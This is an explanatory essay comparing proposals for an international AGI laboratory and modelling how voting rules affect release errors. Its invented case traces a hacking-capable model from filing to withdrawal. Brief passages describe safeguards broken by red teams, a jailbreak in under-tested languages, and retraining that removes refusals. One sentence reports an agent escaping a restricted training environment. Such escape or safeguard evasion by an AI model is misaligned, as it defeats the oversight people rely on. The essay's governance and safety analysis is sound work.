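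Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes how it worked in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Members invested money and received a return, but their votes depended on how much they used the system. Intelsat initially estimated this use from international telephone traffic. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

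Fourteen kinds of important decision needed support from the US and from other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so some European countries had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on matters such as budgets, contracts or launches, the share needed from other members fell to 8.5%, and the US could go ahead without Europe if those three countries supported it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

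Intelsat gave members free access to all its inventions and technical data, and it never had to decide whether its technology was too dangerous to share. The main problem for a release rule is how an AI version of Intelsat could spread useful capabilities while restricting dangerous ones, and Forethought leaves this open.

### Four proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most restrictive design. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do nearly all the economically useful mental work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban large training runs everywhere else.

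*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares four possible bodies. One would build scientific agreement about risks, and another would set international standards. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would build or buy advanced AI and share it, while an "AI Safety Project" would bring researchers together to make models safer. The Collaborative and the Safety Project would both need access to powerful models.

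*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a European laboratory that would also have the UK, Switzerland and Canada as founding members. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead builds on Intelsat and gives the US the largest role. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

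| Proposal | Who would decide | What it says about release |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Left open | Someone must verify that outputs pose no safety risk before they leave |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Left open | Share useful systems with members, but restrict where the weights go |
| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | Political representatives of the members, with votes partly weighted by investment | Open weights at first, licensed weights for riskier models, hosted access for the most dangerous |
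| "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | Member countries, with votes weighted by their shares in the project | Deployment and release of weights need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members |

MAGIC has the clearest burden of proof. If its staff could not prove a design safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. Even researchers in member countries would receive its findings only after vetting, because a method for making a small model more capable might also make the largest models more dangerous. But the proposal does not specify who would verify that a design is safe. *Taking control* (2023), which also calls for MAGIC, would let work proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had found it safe and beneficial, but it includes no voting rule for resolving disagreements between the two groups.

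Ho and colleagues are more concerned with the conflict between sharing a technology and keeping it from spreading. They suggest excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or requiring members to accept common rules first. They also point out that researchers can build tests and attack a model's safeguards through hosted access. Studying a model's inner workings requires the weights, but researchers often don't need those of the newest model. A member could therefore take part in much of the safety work without holding a dangerous model.

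In the CERN for AI design, a Scaling and Deployment Board of independent experts would advise on releases, and the members' political representatives would approve the important ones. The board would also help write the laboratory's safety framework and audit how well staff followed it, so it would partly be checking its own work. Licensing would create another conflict of interest. Companies would receive model weights in exchange for funding the laboratory's programs, which would give the laboratory a financial reason to decide that a model was safe enough to license.

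Forethought proposes the most exact rule. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% in total. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train their own frontier models, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

The two-thirds vote would restrain the US less than it appears to, because companies could own shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would hold at most 77%, and the US would have at least 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The US would still need six of the nine founders to agree, but the draft treaty in the note's appendix leaves out that condition when it describes the vote. The final text would need to restore it.

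### How the voting rule changes the errors

Suppose a laboratory has five members with one vote each. Faced with a dangerous model, each member wrongly approves it 10% of the time. Faced with a safe one, each wrongly refuses it 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority releases a dangerous model when three, four or five members are wrong at once:

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.9%.

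The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three members make the mistake, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four do. The same method gives the other figures.

| Votes needed for release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of releasing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 41% | 99.97% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 94% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 74% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

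Unanimity prevents almost every dangerous release, but it also blocks two-thirds of the safe ones. The best rule depends on how much harm a dangerous release would do. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous and releasing a safe one brings 1 unit of benefit. A simple majority then gives the best average result if a dangerous release would do less than about 2,500 units of harm. Between 2,500 and about 90,000 units, requiring four votes out of five is best, and above that, unanimity is best. Since a developer can shut down hosted access before most of the harm occurs, it makes sense to require more votes for open weights than for hosted access.

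The top row of the table is an example of what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take a step alone, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for everyone, and is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. The problem grows with the number of people. With ten members instead of five, the chance that somebody releases the dangerous model rises from 41% to 65%. Scientific journals had the same problem with the horsepox paper, which needed only one willing editor to be published.

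Unanimity has the opposite fault, because it lets the most pessimistic member decide. Members can reduce both kinds of error by sharing what they know before they vote. A member who is about to approve a model but learns that the other four would refuse has good reason to ask what they have noticed.

But sharing information also makes members' mistakes less independent. Suppose all five members read the same test report, and for 5% of dangerous models the report is so misleading that everyone approves. Each member is still wrong about 10% of dangerous models overall. Under majority rule, the group now releases 5.1% of dangerous models instead of 0.9%. If approval must be unanimous, it releases 5.0% instead of 0.001%, so requiring two more votes barely reduces the risk.

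The laboratory could get more protection from a second group of testers than from a stricter voting rule. If two groups each independently miss the danger 5% of the time, both miss it 0.25% of the time. The improvement would be smaller in practice because the groups would share some methods and blind spots. They should at least not see each other's results until both have finished. Members could likewise write down their estimates before they meet, so that they benefit from discussion without following whoever speaks first.

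### One model from filing to withdrawal

None of the four proposals follows a particular model through a release decision. The invented case below does, using untested rules inferred from the history of recombinant DNA, biosecurity and AI. That history shows what went wrong when a rule was missing, but not that the rule would have solved the problem.

Five countries run the laboratory. Its research director proposes releases, a separate assessment office tests the models, and a release board with one representative from each country votes.

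| Step | Who decides | Burden of proof | Evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | The assessment office, which accepts or returns the file | Research director | Attempted break-ins, tests of internal monitoring | After 30 days |
| Vetted access | Three of five board members | Research director | Two test reports, security checks on users, a rehearsed shutdown | After 90 days, when access ends unless the board renews it |
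| Public hosted access | Three of five | Research director | Repairs by defenders, long attacks on the final safeguards | Every six months |
| Open weights | Four of five | Research director | Attempts to retrain the model for harm, comparison with existing open models | If refused, after six months |
| Suspension | Any one member for 14 days, then three of five | Whoever wants the suspension, until the board confirms the danger | A written account of the misuse or jailbreak | On day 14 |

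In January, before anyone has tested a particular model, the board sets pass marks for models that can find serious software flaws. The public can use such a model only after users have installed repairs for 70% of the serious flaws it has found, and two teams of skilled attackers have failed for eight weeks to get past its safeguards. The board sets these numbers in advance because supporters of the K-12 exemption changed their criterion after some strains survived longer than expected. The numbers are still judgments, and the board publishes its reasons for them.

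The January rules also include a procedure for changing them, because NIH's first recombinant DNA rules had none and stayed unchanged for two and a half years. Anyone may propose a change. The board publishes the proposal for 30 days, then votes and records the evidence it relied on. A new pass mark never applies to a model already under review, so nobody can lower the standard to get a particular model through.

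Intelsat's founders also planned for revision by signing interim agreements and promising to negotiate permanent ones later. This made it easier for countries with little bargaining power to join. The permanent agreements took effect nine years after the interim ones and capped the US share of the votes at 40%. AI changes too fast for a nine-year wait, so a laboratory would also need triggers that force an early review. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a plan that lists such triggers in advance and the extra checks each would bring into force.

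On March 1 the research director submits a model to the board for a decision on release. The model has found 2,000 serious flaws in software used by hospitals, banks and power companies. The application states the level of access requested, who would use the model and how it would be shut down. Until the board votes, only named staff may use the model.

The research director may argue for release but has no say over the assessors' jobs, budget or choice of tests. This separates promotion from approval, unlike the bird flu review, where NIH organized the meeting to reconsider the studies it had funded. At this laboratory, members inclined to refuse a release choose half of the outside speakers.

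**Vetted access.** On April 1 the two groups of testers report separately that, without safeguards, the model can turn many of the flaws into working attacks. The dangerous ability is no longer in dispute, so the decision depends on who will use the model and how well the laboratory can control them. The board votes unanimously to give 60 organizations access for 90 days through the laboratory's own servers.

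A permanent office checks applicants' identities and security against published criteria, and rejected applicants can appeal to an outside panel. The members set up this office before they have anything to share. Without a channel for limited sharing, the board might have to choose between telling everyone and telling almost nobody, as US biosecurity advisers did with the bird flu papers in 2012.

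By the end of June, users have installed repairs for 45% of the flaws. That is below the pass mark, so the board renews vetted access without widening it.

**Public access.** The attack teams start work in July. In the sixth week, one team gets past the safeguards. The laboratory fixes the weakness, and the eight weeks start again. The board requires more than a count of failed attacks, because the 3/*n* rule assumes the attempts are independent.

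By October 15, repairs have reached 74% and neither team has broken the new safeguards. The board approves public hosted access by four votes to one. The dissenting member publishes a prediction that people will get around the filter by writing in languages the attackers hardly tested.

Publishing the dissent matters because public accounts can otherwise omit doubts, as they did with those about gene transfer after the Falmouth meeting on K-12. A dissent that makes a specific prediction also helps the laboratory's monitoring staff, who now know to watch for requests in those languages.

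**Suspension.** In January a user writing in one of those languages gets the model to produce a working attack. The dissenting member suspends public access for 14 days, while the 60 vetted organizations keep theirs. The assessors reproduce the attack within a week, and the board votes to continue the suspension. From then on, the research director has to show that the safeguards work in every language the model can use. Public access resumes in March after new tests.

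Letting one member suspend access reverses the logic of the unilateralist's curse. If each of the five members has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. But a 14-day suspension would lose only about 1.5% of the benefit of release, assuming the same rate of loss as in the earlier example, where a six-month delay lost a fifth. The rules do not allow a second suspension based on the same evidence, which prevents a member from using repeated suspensions as a permanent veto.

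The laboratory keeps usage records at every level of hosted access, even after the board has relaxed other requirements, because it can tighten its rules again only if it knows what users are doing. When NIH exempted most work with E. coli K-12, it also stopped receiving the notices that could have helped it detect a mistake.

**Open weights.** The research director then asks to publish the weights. Assessors find that a little retraining removes the model's refusals and that no open model matches its hacking ability. Only one member votes in favor. The director may apply again in six months, or sooner if someone else publishes an equally capable model.

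### Copies and early access

The voting rules work only while members do not have their own copies of the model. A country with a full copy can use or release it without the others' approval, which is the situation in the top row of the voting table. Copies also give thieves more targets. If each of five national copies has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is nearly 10%.

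A commenter on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* argues that keeping the technology from spreading would be "hard, if not impossible" in a multilateral project, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Forethought's proposal partly addresses this. The laboratory would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Half of the computing centers would be in the US, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in case the US tried to take over the project.

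The encryption plan depends on technology that may not be ready, as the note acknowledges. Splitting the weights would also protect a stored model better than one in use, since computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it. And a country may not need the weights. Ho and colleagues warn that people with access could train an imitation on the model's answers or learn enough about its design to build another. MAGIC would try to prevent this by dividing research among separate teams, monitoring scientists' lives, and threatening those who leak secrets with prison. These measures might work for a small staff, but many good researchers would refuse to work under them.

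Under Petropoulos and colleagues' plan, a member that passed on technology without permission could lose its votes, its access and eventually its membership. These penalties would deter a country that depends on the laboratory for future models, but would do much less to stop one that already had the model it wanted. The laboratory should therefore keep every copy of its models on its own computers and limit how many questions any user can ask.

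Members could also misuse early access without copying anything. If the laboratory gave out its 60 places according to Forethought's ownership shares, American organizations would receive 31, while those in the other eight founding countries would share nine. A hospital's need for protection doesn't depend on how much its government invested, though the US might still deserve a large share based on need because it has many important software companies.

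It would be fairer to choose users by how many people rely on the software they maintain, with a few places reserved for each member and for countries outside the project. The laboratory should also require users to report every serious flaw to the people who can repair it. Otherwise an intelligence agency could use its early access to collect flaws for its own attacks. Attackers could also use published repairs to attack countries without access.

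### Vetoes and walkouts

Under Forethought's rule, no major decision could pass without the US, since the other countries together would have less than half the votes. Four of the nine founders could also block a release by refusing together. The invented laboratory gives no country a veto over hosted access or open weights. This is fairer to small members, but it may make the laboratory impossible to create. Forethought argues that any workable design has to appeal to the US, and a government that supplies most of the money and chips is unlikely to accept one vote in five.

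A compromise could give large investors more votes while requiring support from several countries for any release. Suppose one country has 52% of the votes and four others have 12% each. If a release needs both 60% of the votes and support from three of the five countries, the largest investor can block a release alone but needs two partners to approve one.

Vetoes are a greater problem when the board wants to restrict access. A government whose companies depend on a model might refuse to withdraw it, even after clear evidence of harm. The compromise should therefore apply only to widening access. Any three countries should be able to continue a suspension, regardless of how much they have invested.

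Intelsat's rule for breaking deadlocks would also need to change. If members could not agree on a launch for 60 days, the voting threshold dropped, which helped to get the satellite system built. If the same rule applied to AI releases, supporters of a dangerous model could get it released with fewer votes by waiting 60 days. It would be safer to lower the threshold after 60 days for urgent restrictions, and to leave access unchanged whenever members cannot agree to widen it.

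No voting rule can stop a powerful member from leaving or ignoring a vote. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British government testers, and the testers had no right to object. A treaty could give each member a legal right to the laboratory's test results, but it would be hard to enforce against the country that hosts half of the computers. Kill switches could prevent that country from using the model on those computers, but they would give every government with access to the switches a way to sabotage the project.

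### Faster rivals and a shared limit

In the invented case, seven and a half months passed between the filing and public access. Open models are roughly six months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so an outsider might publish an equally capable model before the laboratory had finished. If that happens, the board should meet within 14 days, because withholding the laboratory's model would then deprive defenders of help without keeping much from attackers. But the board should act only after outsiders have published such a model. Acting on a forecast would repeat the companies' mistake of loosening a rule because a rival might move first.

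Careful voting can also do little to reduce the overall risk when outside developers have similar models. Suppose three companies build equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing its own. The chance that at least one does so is about 27.1%. Adding an international laboratory that decides by majority raises the total to 27.7%, so eliminating the laboratory's mistakes entirely would lower the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points.

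For this reason, MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would both restrict training outside the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest prohibiting training runs above roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while Forethought would require approval above 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times more. A fixed limit soon becomes outdated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. If better training methods caused all of that drop, a model that now requires 10<sup>27</sup> operations would need only 10<sup>26</sup> two years later. Both proposals would allow officials to adjust the limit, but both would need enough countries to enforce it.

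OpenAI has suggested limiting what models can do instead of how much computing power goes into them. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on such limits. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes their two principles, which are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people.

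Their suggested measure is perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of one-half in one place and one-eighth in another, the typical probability is one-quarter (the square root of 1/2 × 1/8), and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

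A shared measure would let companies compare their models without revealing how they built them. The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI reports that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent had escaped a restricted training environment. It argues that common rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

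Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a capability is safe to release. Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability by removing security material from the training data. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it could be almost the same for models trained with and without that material. It also misses abilities that come from giving a model software tools or more time to work, and a company could game it by choosing what text the model trains on. Perplexity could still be used to trigger an assessment. A developer would have to file for one when its model crossed an agreed level, and direct tests of hacking or biology would then determine who could use the model.

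Constantin also notes that the proposal does not specify what the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair as long as each company can decide for itself when its safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if companies later agree on a numerical limit and accept inspections. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the company has a strong reason to want the limits to rise.

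An international laboratory could do some of the checking, since it would have the staff and computers to test advanced models. But it would then be inspecting its competitors, who would have reason to fear that it might copy their methods or delay their releases. The office that assesses models would therefore need to be independent of the whole laboratory, with its own treaty and budget, and the laboratory's models would have to pass the same tests as everyone else's.
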